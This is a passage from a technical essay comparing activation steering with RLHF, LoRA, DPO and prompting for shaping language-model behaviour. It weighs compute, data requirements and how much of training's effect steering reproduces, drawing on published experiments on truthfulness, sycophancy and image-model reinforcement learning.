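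Many training runs are larger, such as that of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which was trained on 5.3 million sampled answers. One training setup in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) uses 128 prompts per step and 8 answers per prompt, each up to 3,072 tokens. A single step can generate up to 3.1 million tokens, five times the entire steering budget.

Thinking Machines Lab argues that reinforcement learning needs more compute because it gives the model less information per token. In supervised training, every token of the example answer provides information. In the common kind of reinforcement learning, a whole answer gets one score, which carries roughly one bit. If answers are thousands of tokens long, the model learns about a thousand times less from each token.

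Any method that learns from ready-made examples therefore needs far less compute than RLHF. In the worked example, LoRA also uses 100 to 1,000 times less compute than RLHF. Using LoRA inside the reinforcement learning run saves much less, because the model still has to generate all the answers. Compute per token falls only from five forward tokens to four. Thinking Machines Lab did find that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning in this setting, even at rank 1.

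One RLHF run can also shape many behaviours at once, whereas a steering vector usually targets one. If a developer needed 50 behaviours and repeated the procedure for each, steering would take 30 million forward tokens, still about a tenth of what the RLHF run takes. This comparison assumes that the 50 vectors work together and have the same effect as the training. If the developer fits a vector to imitate a model trained with reinforcement learning, someone has to run that training first.

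### The cost of a sparse autoencoder

The first sparse autoencoders for language models were small. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports training runs of under an hour on one GPU, with 5 to 50 million activations. Later costs for a single autoencoder vary widely:

- In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025), two GPUs trained 30 autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B in 60 hours. That is four GPU-hours each, for about 500 million tokens.
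- In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an autoencoder trained on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU.
- In *Teach the Way It Thinks*, autoencoders for one layer of two models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters took 352 and 116 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip. These had 64 features for every number in the activation, an unusually large dictionary.

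Recording a 7-billion-parameter model's activations on 1.5 billion tokens takes up to 1.5 billion forward tokens, before any training of the autoencoder. This is 2,500 times the token budget for the difference in means. A developer who trained the autoencoder only for steering would save at most 100,000 forward tokens per behaviour by not computing a difference in means, so saving 1.5 billion would take at least 15,000 behaviours.

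Covering a whole model takes far more compute. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Google DeepMind (2024) also gave the figure as about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. Its researchers saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

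Once a laboratory has released such a collection, other people can download it and need compute only for the search. Laboratories also train autoencoders mainly to study how models work, so it would be unfair to count all of the training compute towards steering. But a developer whose model has no public autoencoder would have to train one just for steering, and a difference in means would take far less compute.

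### Running the steered model

Adding a steering vector to the residual stream takes 4,096 additions per token, compared with 14 billion operations for the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues found that steering Gemma 2 with a difference-in-means vector or an autoencoder feature caused no meaningful slowdown at either 2 or 9 billion parameters.

Xu and colleagues did find a slowdown. Their tool adds steering to vLLM, a program that serves a model to many users efficiently. They steered with all-zero vectors so that only the speed could change, not the answers. The table shows how much throughput, in tokens per second, the 1.5-billion-parameter model lost compared with ordinary vLLM.

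| What they steered | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 11% | 14% | 10% | 4% |
| All 28 layers | 21% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| All layers, three vectors | 34% | 23% | 19% | 9% |

The paper calls this overhead minimal, which is reasonable for long answers to many requests but less so for a single short request with three vectors. Steering adds too little arithmetic to explain the slowdown. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) offers a likely explanation from a robot-control model, where multiplying the activation by a large matrix took about as long as adding a vector. The delay came from the hook, the code that interrupts the model at a layer to change its activations. A fixed delay matters more when the model is small and the serving software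 is fast, which might be why Jin and colleagues saw no slowdown.

The choice of software can affect throughput much more than the steering method does. Xu and colleagues steered all layers while generating many long answers, and measured 7,074 tokens per second with their own tool, compared with 653 and 317 for two older tools, pyreft and repeng. vLLM without steering reached 7,563. Most of the gap comes from the slower general-purpose library that the older tools run on, but a developer who had to give up vLLM to use repeng would still lose 96% of the throughput.

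Even a small slowdown adds up over a long deployment. If steering reduces throughput by 5%, then over 6.4 billion tokens the loss equals 320 million forward tokens, as much compute as the RLHF run in the example used. A popular service could process that many tokens quickly. A model changed by RLHF or full fine-tuning runs at its original speed, and a LoRA model does too after the developer adds BA to the original weights. Someone who steers every token at a fixed strength can also avoid the slowdown by storing the vector in the model's bias.

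More elaborate steering methods can't use that shortcut. Jin and colleagues train one network on about 16,000 concepts, after which it can steer towards a new concept from a written description. They use the same strength for every concept, so they don't have to search for the right one. But the network has to run several times for every token, which made generation 52% slower on the 2-billion-parameter model and 39% slower on the larger one. They expect better-optimized code to roughly halve the slowdown. HyperSteer, which also works from a description, adds almost nothing per token but made reading the prompt take more than three times as long.

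### A steering prompt is cheap too

People often say that steering saves the compute needed to process a long instruction on every request. Wu calculates the size of this saving in *On representation steering*. While a model generates text, it stores a key and a value vector for every earlier token at every layer in the KV cache, so that the attention step doesn't have to recompute them. A steering prompt takes up part of this cache. If the prompt has x tokens and the whole context has C, its share is x/C.

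A 100-token prompt takes up 2.4% of the cache in a 4,096-token context. Wu puts the extra memory below 5% for prompts of 50 to 400 tokens once the context exceeds a few thousand tokens. That estimate is slightly optimistic for the longest prompts, since 400 tokens take up about 10% of a 4,096-token context and fall below 5% only when the context exceeds 8,000 tokens. A steering vector adds about 0.02%, so it saves memory compared with a prompt, but the prompt already uses little.

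The extra computation is also small. When the model generates a token, it has to attend to the prompt as well as to the rest of the text. Wu's formula for the share of the work this adds is:

x(2dₖ + dᵥ) / [C(2dₖ + dᵥ) + 4H²]

Here dₖ and dᵥ are the widths of the keys and values, and H is the width of the residual stream. For a 400-token prompt in a 4,096-token context, Wu's table gives 0.24%. That estimate uses a width of 64 for the keys and values, which is too small for a whole layer of most 7-billion-parameter models. With a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 4%. Both figures are comparable to or smaller than the slowdown that Xu and colleagues measured for steering in vLLM.

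These formulas cover generation, but the model also has to read the prompt first. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) measured the reading time for an agent that retrieves advice from earlier tasks, either as text or as a steering vector. Reading the prompt took 280 milliseconds with the advice as text and 71 with steering. But for steering, the program also built a new vector and chose a new strength for each request, which took another 208 milliseconds. Including retrieval, the total was 294 milliseconds with text and 293 with steering.

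A vector computed in advance would avoid those 208 milliseconds. However, serving software can also save time on a prompt that stays the same, by storing its keys and values and reusing them. Steering therefore saves the most compute at run time when a reusable vector replaces a long prompt whose keys and values can't be reused.

### When the model changes

A steering vector is made for one model's activations, and any further training can change those activations. An old vector may still work after a small update, but the developer has to test it. Recomputing the vector with the difference in means takes another 600,000 forward tokens per behaviour, or 30 million for 50 behaviours. LoRA has the same problem, because its matrices adjust weights that the update has changed.

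Some of the work of training sparse autoencoders can be reused. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the base versions of Google's Gemma 3 models and then fine-tuned them for the chat versions, which was faster than starting from scratch. But moving from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 required a new collection of autoencoders. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025).

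Steering vectors take up much less storage than fine-tuned weights. At two bytes per number, a vector for one layer takes up 8 kilobytes. A rank-1 LoRA for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters and takes up 6 megabytes, while a fully fine-tuned copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes. A developer could keep thousands of vectors for different customers or situations in very little space.

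The cost of labour is harder to estimate. Ostermann and colleagues report that steering still relies on custom code and manual tuning, while LoRA has mature, widely used tools. Wu makes a similar point about prompts, which need no extra files or changes to the serving software. If steering takes only a few minutes of computation on one GPU, an engineer's afternoon adapting the code to a new model could easily cost more than the computation.

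## Does steering need less data?

There is good evidence that a few dozen to a few hundred examples are enough to find a usable steering vector. It is much less clear that fine-tuning would do worse with the same examples, and steering has a data advantage only if it would. Supporters of steering often treat these two claims as one.

### How few examples are enough

Early work in 2023 used the fewest examples. Activation addition used a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Rimsky, Gabrieli et al., 2023), which introduced CAA, reports that this didn't work consistently across behaviours and was easily disrupted by longer prompts or prompts with contrary information. CAA used many more pairs to reduce the noise, from 290 for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) to 1,000 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

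Language models wrote these pairs, so they required little human labour. RLHF and DPO can reduce human labour in the same way, by using preference labels from other models.

The best-known claim about data comes from Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They wanted LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, to answer more truthfully. Their method steers the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention step:

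1. For each head, train a simple classifier to predict from the head's output whether an answer is true.
2. Select the 48 heads whose classifiers are most accurate.
3. At each of these heads, compute the difference in means between true and false answers.
4. While the model generates an answer, push each head's output along its direction, by 15 times the standard deviation of the activations along it.

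They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. The main score combines truthfulness with informativeness, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

Li and colleagues say that their method needs as few as 40 samples, whereas RLHF requires huge annotation resources. The 40 samples are questions, each with about seven labelled answers, so the method used about 300 labels. Choosing the steering strength and the number of heads took roughly another 40 questions. For the Alpaca result, they computed the directions from far more data, about 400 questions and 3,000 labelled answers, which is half of the benchmark.

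Even so, 40 questions seem to have been enough for LLaMA-7B. With directions from those 40, or 5% of the questions, its score rose from 30.5% to 43.5%. Using half the questions, ten times as many, brought no visible improvement, with a score of 42.3% under a slightly different test procedure. Truthfulness also levelled off early as the number of questions gradually increased.

The comparison with RLHF is less certain, because the paper didn't test RLHF on this task. It cites earlier work in which general RLHF barely improved TruthfulQA scores, and acknowledges that it is unknown how well RLHF aimed at truthfulness would do with the same 5% of the questions.

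### Why an average settles quickly

A difference in means needs few examples because the noise in an average shrinks as the number of examples grows. Suppose the difference between the two activations in pair i is:

dᵢ = μ + eᵢ

Here μ is the difference that all the pairs share, and eᵢ is whatever else differs in pair i. If the eᵢ are independent and have mean zero, the steering vector from N pairs is μ plus an error of typical length s‖μ‖/√N, where s is the typical length of eᵢ divided by the length of μ.

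In a space with thousands of dimensions, the leftover error is usually almost at right angles to μ. The cosine similarity between the estimated vector and μ, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, is then approximately:

cos ≈ 1 / √(1 + s²/N)

For example, suppose the incidental differences in a pair are typically three times as large as the shared one, so s = 3.

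| Pairs | Cosine similarity to μ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 40 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.96 |
| 250 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A vector from one pair is mostly noise, which fits the erratic results of activation addition. By 40 pairs the direction is roughly right, and going from 100 pairs to 1,000 changes it very little. The formula doesn't include the number of entries in the vector, so a vector with 4,096 entries doesn't need 4,096 examples. More noise does increase the number of pairs needed, and with s = 10 the same accuracy would take about 11 times as many.

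Averaging only removes differences that vary from pair to pair. Rimsky and colleagues found that activations on their multiple-choice questions always clustered by answer letter. If the sycophantic answer had been (A) in every pair, the letter would have been part of μ, and adding more such pairs wouldn't have removed it. Similarly, if every pair is about politics, the average gives a direction for political sycophancy, which may not work for flattery about a user's poetry. The estimate can therefore stop changing early and still differ from the direction the developer wanted. Past a hundred or so examples, a developer usually gains more from different kinds of examples than from more of the same kind.

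Fine-tuning has no such simple guarantee. Even a small LoRA has millions of trainable parameters and can fit a few dozen examples in many ways, some of which won't carry over to new questions. It is therefore reasonable to expect fine-tuning to need more data, but this argument doesn't show how much more.

### Learning general preferences from 250 examples

Truthfulness is one concept, whereas a preference dataset for RLHF or DPO covers many of the things that make one answer better than another. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, tested whether steering could learn from this kind of data. Their method uses one sparse autoencoder at an early layer to describe the prompt, and another at a later layer to change the answer. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. From N examples, the program computes a table:

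Aᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₖ gᵢ(xₖ) [ρⱼ(yₖ⁺) − ρⱼ(yₖ⁻)]

- gᵢ(x) is 1 if feature i is unusually active in the prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- ρⱼ(y) is the fraction of the answer's tokens on which feature j is active.

For instance, if a feature for filler phrases is active on 4% of the tokens in the preferred answer and 12% in the rejected one, the example contributes −0.08. The table averages these contributions, so computing it requires no gradient training. For a new prompt, the program adds up the table rows for the 32 most active prompt features. It then weakens the 16 answer features with the lowest totals, but only on tokens where they are already active.

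Wedgwood and colleagues compared this with DPO, using either 250 examples or the full dataset of about 61,000. The next table gives the change from the starting model's score on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model grades out of 10.

| Model | DSPA, 250 examples | DSPA, full data | DPO, 250 examples | DPO, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.04 | +0.48 | 0.00 | +0.45 |
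| Gemma 2 9B | +0.43 | +0.63 | −0.29 | +0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.57 | +0.74 | +0.22 | +1.40 |

On the two larger models, DSPA kept about two thirds to three quarters of its improvement with 1/244 of the data, while DPO lost most or all of its own. With the full data, DPO did about as well as DSPA on the Gemma models and nearly twice as well on Qwen3-8B. These results are consistent with steering finding something simple quickly and then no longer improving, while training can keep learning from more examples. But Wedgwood and colleagues did only limited tuning of DPO, so it might do better than these figures suggest with either amount of data.

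They also report that DSPA remained stable with as few as 100 examples. They tested this only on Gemma 2 2B, where the score with 250 examples was just 0.04 above the starting model's. A method that had no effect would be equally stable, so this is weak evidence that 100 examples are enough.

On AlpacaEval, a second benchmark that also uses a language model as the judge, DSPA scored higher than DPO on all three models with 250 examples. Wedgwood and colleagues say that DSPA can rival RAHF-SCIT, a two-stage fine-tuning method, when preference data is scarce. With 250 examples, DSPA scored higher than RAHF-SCIT on MT-Bench but lower on AlpacaEval for all three models. On Gemma 2 2B, DSPA's AlpacaEval score with 250 examples was lower than the unsteered model's.

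The figure of 250 also leaves out the autoencoders' earlier extra training on HH-RLHF, a large public collection of conversations with human preference labels. That training used only the text, not the labels, but it mattered for the larger Gemma model. On a cheaper version of MT-Bench, the 9B model scored 3.48 with these autoencoders and 3.04 with the public ones. Wedgwood and colleagues also used MT-Bench questions to justify their choice of layers and strength, so the scores may overstate the method's performance somewhat.

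Their proof that the table settles with little data is also weaker than the experiments. If a prompt feature is active in Nᵢ examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in its averages is at most:

√(2 ln(2d/δ) / Nᵢ)

where d is the number of answer features, about 16,000. For 95% confidence, this comes to 0.33 when the feature is active in all 250 examples. When it is active in only 25 of them, the bound is 1.04, which is useless because the differences themselves can only lie between −1 and 1. The bound allows for the worst possible noise, and real answers are presumably much more regular.

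The features that DSPA changed help explain why so few examples were enough. Wedgwood and colleagues had a language model sort the 50 features that the method most tends to weaken. It classed 34 as managing the flow of conversation, such as filler phrases and polite openings, and only 5 as about content. In a random sample of 50 features, the counts were 15 and 18. Conversational features like these appear in almost every answer, so their averages become stable after a few examples. Few of the 50 had any direct connection to safety, so the result is little evidence of whether 250 examples could teach a model to refuse dangerous requests.

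### The same examples, used for steering and for fine-tuning

Li and colleagues gave each method the same 5% of TruthfulQA questions. For fine-tuning, they trained all of LLaMA-7B's weights on the answers, alternating with ordinary web text to limit damage to the model's other abilities. For few-shot prompting, they put worked examples in the prompt.

| Method | Truthful and informative | Truthful |
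|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| Steering | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |

Steering scored higher than fine-tuning, but by only two points on truthfulness. Most of its lead in the combined score came from the fine-tuned model giving less informative answers. With these examples, few-shot prompting beat both methods, and it needs no access to the model's internals.

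Alex Turner and his colleagues on CAA ran a closer comparison in 2023, which Turner described in a blog post. They used the same multiple-choice questions about sycophancy for both methods. For steering, they computed a difference in mean activations at layer 15 of Llama 2 7B Chat. For fine-tuning, they trained only layer 15 to choose the sycophantic letter or, in a separate run, the non-sycophantic letter. The fine-tuned models gave the intended answer on over 95% of held-out multiple-choice questions, so they had learned the task they were trained on.

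Then they asked open-ended questions, such as whether to pretend to like a friend's dress, and used Claude 2, an Anthropic model, to judge which answers were sycophantic.

| Change to the model | Sycophantic free-form answers |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Fine-tuned towards sycophancy | 12.5% |
| Steered towards sycophancy | 22% |
| Fine-tuned away from sycophancy | 2% |
| Steered away from sycophancy | 1% |

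Steering increased sycophancy by 14 points, and fine-tuning increased it by 4.5. Turner points out that fine-tuning could have learned the same vector by changing a bias term in layer 15, so the difference must come from how each method uses the data to work out its change to the model.

Turner's explanation is that a fine-tuning example produces almost no further correction once the model chooses the right letter with near certainty. The difference in means, by contrast, compares thousands of activations after each of the two letters, and those activations may also reflect whether the model is about to justify a flattering answer or an honest one.

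In the comments, a critic objected that the original dispute had been about reducing sycophancy. Fine-tuning had almost eliminated it, so steering had nothing measurable left to add. Turner replied that both methods had brought the rate too close to zero for a difference to show, and offered to repeat the experiment with harder questions. The reply is fair, but the 14-point advantage was in making the model more sycophantic, so the test does not show which method is better at removing sycophancy, the use that matters for alignment.

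The training data also favoured steering in this comparison. The fine-tuning runs trained on the letters A and B, whereas a developer who wanted less flattering prose would fine-tune on examples of such prose. The runs also used only one answer from each pair, while the steering vector used both. DPO would also have used both, but the team didn't test it.

Results in the final version of the CAA paper are less favourable to steering. Rimsky and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the same data as the steering vectors for each of seven behaviours, then measured the probability it gave to the answer letter matching the behaviour on 50 held-out questions. Fine-tuning had a larger effect in the intended direction than a steering vector at a strength of 1 or −1 in 12 of 14 comparisons, two for each behaviour. For myopia (preferring immediate rewards), fine-tuning against the behaviour reduced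 the probability from 0.75 to 0.00, while subtracting the vector reduced it only to 0.40. A higher steering strength might have narrowed the gap.

One of the two exceptions was training towards sycophancy, where steering had done so well in the blog post. This time the fine-tuned model chose the sycophantic letter on only 44% of held-out questions. Because the run failed at its own training task, it is a poor baseline, and the failure suggests that the settings needed more work. These tests suggest that the fine-tuned model learned the multiple-choice task better, while the steering vector's effect carried over better to free-form answers in the one direction where the questions left room for a difference.

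### Subtracting two fine-tunes

In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2026), Fierro and Roger used contrasting examples to change the weights instead of the activations. They called the method contrastive weight steering:

1. Generate answers to simple questions under an instruction to show a behaviour, and again under an instruction to show its opposite.
2. Remove the instructions and fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, using LoRA.
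3. Subtract the weights of one copy from those of the other, and add a multiple of the difference to the original model.

If the original weights are θ₀ and the two fine-tuned copies are θ⁺ and θ⁻, the new weights are:

θ₀ + k(θ⁺ − θ⁻)

The number k plays the same role as the steering strength. The subtraction removes what the two copies have in common, as a difference in means does. For example, if both copies learned to write shorter answers, most of that change would cancel.

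Weight steering often generalized further than activation steering before the model's general abilities deteriorated. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on sycophancy questions that differed more from the training examples than the questions in earlier studies did. Weight steering was better at changing the content of the answers, not just their tone.

In another experiment, Fierro and Roger trained a model on school mathematics problems in a way that taught it never to refuse. They then tried to restore refusals using a narrow set of plainly harmful requests, and tested the model on harmful questions phrased as mathematics problems. Activation steering with the refusal examples failed, while weight steering worked. Mixing the refusal examples into the training data also generalized surprisingly well, so in this experiment ordinary fine-tuning on those examples worked better than activation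 steering.

These experiments compared weight steering mainly with one kind of activation steering, which computes a vector for a personality trait. Other ways of finding or applying the vector might do better. The tasks were also fairly simple, and Fierro and Roger checked for side effects only with a narrow set of multiple-choice tests. But they did little to optimize their own method, so the results don't depend on unusually careful tuning.

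A developer can also fine-tune a model on a narrow set of contrasting examples, and the result may generalise to a wider range of situations. Steering's small datasets are therefore weaker evidence of an advantage over fine-tuning than they first appear. Some of the benefit that people attribute to working with activations may come from contrasting a behaviour with its opposite, which a developer can also do with weights. Activation steering might still have the advantage when there are only a few dozen examples. Contrastive weight steering takes two training runs, so a developer who uses it to get more from scarce data loses much of the compute saving that activation steering offers.

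Steering one behaviour takes far less data than RLHF or full-scale DPO. Steering many behaviours narrows the gap, as it does for compute. At 300 pairs each, 50 behaviours would take 15,000 pairs, about a quarter of the 61,000 examples in the full DPO runs.

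## How much of the effect of training steering reproduces

Steering's savings in compute and data matter only if it changes a model's behaviour about as much as training does. That depends largely on how the developer computes the vector. Vectors computed as a difference in means take the least compute but usually have a much smaller effect than training. Vectors trained by gradient descent come closer to the effect of training and sometimes match it, but the most impressive of these results depended on reinforcement learning, which steering is supposed to replace.

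### Steering, fine-tuning and prompting on the same tasks

Wu and colleagues released the benchmark AxBench in 2025 to compare ways of making a model write about a given concept. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) describes the benchmark and collects the published scores for two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. AxBench has 500 concepts for each model, drawn at random from the features of a sparse autoencoder at layer 20. Each concept has 72 training examples, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. An example contains an ordinary prompt, the same prompt with an instruction to express the concept, and a stronger language model's answer that follows the instruction.

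In the test, a steered or fine-tuned model receives only the ordinary prompt and has to bring the concept into its answer. A language model then grades the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept (c), how fluent it is (f) and how relevant it is to the prompt (r). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades:

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/r)

If any grade is 0, the score is 0. Suppose the concept is the sea and the prompt asks how to boil an egg. A fluent recipe that never mentions the sea scores 0, and so does a fluent paragraph about the sea that doesn't say how to boil an egg. A recipe with full marks for the concept and fluency but 1 for relevance scores 1.5.

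| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.714 | not reported |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Steering, ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Steering, difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Steering, sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |

Prompting had the highest score on both models. On the smaller model, steering with the difference in means scored only a quarter as high as full fine-tuning, while ReFT-r1, which trains its vector by gradient descent, scored 71% as high. Steering with an autoencoder feature came last, even though the concepts were themselves autoencoder features, which should have given it an advantage.

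On the larger model, ReFT-r1 scored slightly higher than LoRA. But LoRA scored lower on the larger model than on the smaller one, while every other method with scores for both models improved. LoRA's settings may have suited the larger model badly, so ReFT-r1's lead there is weak evidence that steering can match fine-tuning.

AxBench also favours prompting to some extent, because a user can ask for a topic in one sentence, while a prompt that makes a model reliably honest is harder to write. The benchmark is therefore a good test of how strongly a method pushes a model towards a concept, but only an indirect test of alignment.

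### What better training of the vector changed

Later methods improved on these scores considerably. The first two rows of the next table show results for RePS, which trains on preferences for and against the concept. The last three come from Heyman and Vandeputte, who trained their interventions to imitate a prompt's effect on the model's activations.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
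| LoRA, trained with RePS | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| One constant vector, trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| One constant vector, imitating a prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Constant vectors at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.783 | 1.053 |
| Vectors of varying strength at every layer, imitating a prompt | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On Gemma 2 9B, adding a constant vector at one layer scored 0.322 when the vector was a difference in means and 0.903 when it was trained to imitate a prompt. Both interventions have the same form, h + αv, so changing only how the vector was computed nearly tripled the score. The best way to compute it differed between models, however. On Gemma 2 2B, the vector trained to imitate a prompt scored about half as much as the one trained with RePS.

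This improvement need not take much compute. ReFT-r1 already scored two to three times as high as the difference in means, and Jin and colleagues cite a small estimate for the compute needed to train one of its vectors. A developer who chooses the difference in means therefore saves little compute and gives up much of the effect.

Heyman and Vandeputte write that activation steering methods "still struggle to outperform prompting", but they are describing the methods that came before theirs. They began by treating a prompt as a kind of steering. Take an answer that the model wrote under an instruction, such as to be sycophantic, and run it through the model twice, with the instruction and without it. The difference at each token is:

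Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

Adding Δᵢ to the activation of every token would reproduce the prompt's effect at that layer exactly. Constant steering assumes that Δᵢ is the same for every token. When Heyman and Vandeputte measured it, they found that prompts change some tokens' activations strongly and leave others almost alone. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation:

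h′ = h + α · ReLU(w·h + b) · v

The vector v is the steering direction, and the vector w and the number b determine how strongly to steer each token. Where w·h + b is negative, the model runs unsteered. Training adjusts all three so that the steered activations match the prompted ones at the steered layer and later layers. The most successful version does this at every layer at once.

This version scored higher than prompting on both models. On Gemma 2 2B, it expressed the concept better partly by making responses less relevant to the prompt. HyperSteer also scored higher than prompting, by 0.011 and 0.016. But it takes a written steering instruction as input for each request, so it is more another way of using a prompt than a replacement for prompting.

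Heyman and Vandeputte also tested three unwanted traits that matter more for alignment: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. They adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then had a language model judge how strongly the answers showed the trait. Across three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, steering with the difference in means scored 29 to 35 out of 100, and prompting scored 72 to 96. Their own method scored 84 to 96 and beat prompting on each model. Constant vectors at every layer, trained in the same way, beat prompting on two of the three models, so most of the improvement didn't require the strength to vary between tokens.

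Constant vectors can work this well because the rest of the model partly corrects them. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the change steering makes to a model's activations with the change a prompt makes. They defined the error as the length of the difference between the two changes divided by the length of the prompt's change, so an unsteered model has an error of 1. A single constant vector had an error above 1 at the layer where they added it, which is worse than no steering, but the error fell below 1 in later layers. With their best method, the error after layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B was smaller than the difference between two prompts that asked for the same trait in different words.

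The method did less well on instructions about format. On IFEval, a test of whether models follow precise instructions, its best version followed 72% of the instructions on Gemma 2 9B, compared with 86% for prompting. Some of these instructions contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, which a single vector for "write in sections" can't convey. When such instructions were excluded, the same version beat prompting on three of four models.

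These experiments suggest that steering can reproduce nearly all of a prompt's effect if the developer trains the intervention. They provide less evidence about whether steering can reproduce the effect of training that teaches a model to do what no prompt could get it to do, because the vectors learned to imitate a prompted model.

### Matching reinforcement learning with constant vectors

Reinforcement learning is a harder test because it often improves a model more than prompting does. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) measured how much of this improvement steering with constant vectors can reproduce in image-generating models. These models turn random noise into a picture over several dozen steps. At each step, the model predicts a velocity, which describes how the noisy picture should change.

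Meral and colleagues took six public image models that other teams had already tuned with reinforcement learning. Some of the rewards measured whether the picture contained the requested text or the right objects. The others came from networks that predict which pictures people prefer. For each model, Meral and colleagues froze the original, untuned version and trained steering vectors for it in three steps:

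1. Generate pictures with the tuned model, and add noise to them.
2. Have the tuned model and the steered original predict a velocity for each noisy picture.
3. Adjust the vectors to make the two predictions more alike.

The third step minimizes the average of:

‖u_s(x, t, y) − u_RL(x, t, y)‖²

Here u_s is the velocity from the steered original model, u_RL is the velocity from the tuned model, x is the noisy picture, t is the amount of noise and y is the prompt. This training does not use the reward.

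The vectors are the same for every prompt. They differ only between image and text tokens, layers, early and late steps, and the two passes the model makes at each step, one with the prompt and one without. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, this comes to 188 vectors with 288,768 numbers in total. The LoRA from the original reinforcement learning has 18.8 million, 65 times as many.

The next table shows the percentage of the tuned model's improvement in reward that the fitted vectors recovered. It also gives the result for a difference in means, which Meral and colleagues computed by subtracting the original model's average activations from the tuned model's.

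| Model | Reward | Difference in means | Fitted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Human preference | 61.0% | 90.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, tuned without a KL penalty | Human preference | 70.8% | 95.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Requested text | 21.5% | 94.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Requested objects | 12.2% | 95.9% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Human preference | 64.7% | 90.0% |
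| FLUX.1-dev, all weights tuned | Human preference | 79.0% | 96.3% |

The fitted vectors recovered at least 90% of the improvement on all six models, and 89.8% and 111.9% on two video models. They also reproduced the tuned models' faults, such as less varied pictures. In paired comparisons, 25 people preferred the fitted vectors' pictures to the original model's 60% to 64% of the time, and to the tuned models' 50% to 51% of the time.

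The difference in means did much worse, especially on text and objects. For human preference on Stable Diffusion, it pointed in nearly the right direction but was too short. For text, lengthening it would not have helped much. When Meral and colleagues removed the fitted vectors' component along the difference in means, the remainder still produced 96% of the gain.

They also checked whether vectors can imitate any small change to the weights, by replacing the trained LoRA with random changes of similar effect and fitting vectors to those. The vectors removed 33% to 44% of the difference in velocity for the random changes, compared with 69% to 87% for the trained LoRA. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to change these models in a way that is unusually easy to reproduce by steering.

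It may seem odd that one set of vectors can help a model write "OPEN" on one sign and "BAKERY" on another. The vectors contain neither word, so the frozen model has to supply it. Meral and colleagues traced most of the effect to the attention step in which the image tokens read from the text tokens. Suppose an image token gives a share m of its attention to the text. If steering shifts all the text keys by the same vector δ, the new share m′ satisfies:

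m′ / (1 − m′) = [m / (1 − m)] · exp(q·δ / √d)

Here q is the image token's query, which depends on the prompt and the picture, and d is the width of the attention head. If two image tokens each give 20% of their attention to the text, and q·δ/√d is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, the same shift raises the first token's share to 40% and lowers the second's to 8%. In the real model, normalization also makes the shift vary between tokens.

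Reinforcement learning is still needed. Fitting the vectors took between 6 and 17 hours on one H100 GPU per image model, but only after another team had produced the tuned model. Meral and colleagues also trained vectors directly with reinforcement learning, starting from zero. These vectors did slightly better than the tuned models, reaching 103.6% of their gain on human preference and 104.6% on text. But the two runs generated about 750,000 and 860,000 pictures and took 123 and 183 GPU-hours on B200s, a newer Nvidia chip. The vectors save storage and memory, but most of the work of generating and scoring samples remains.

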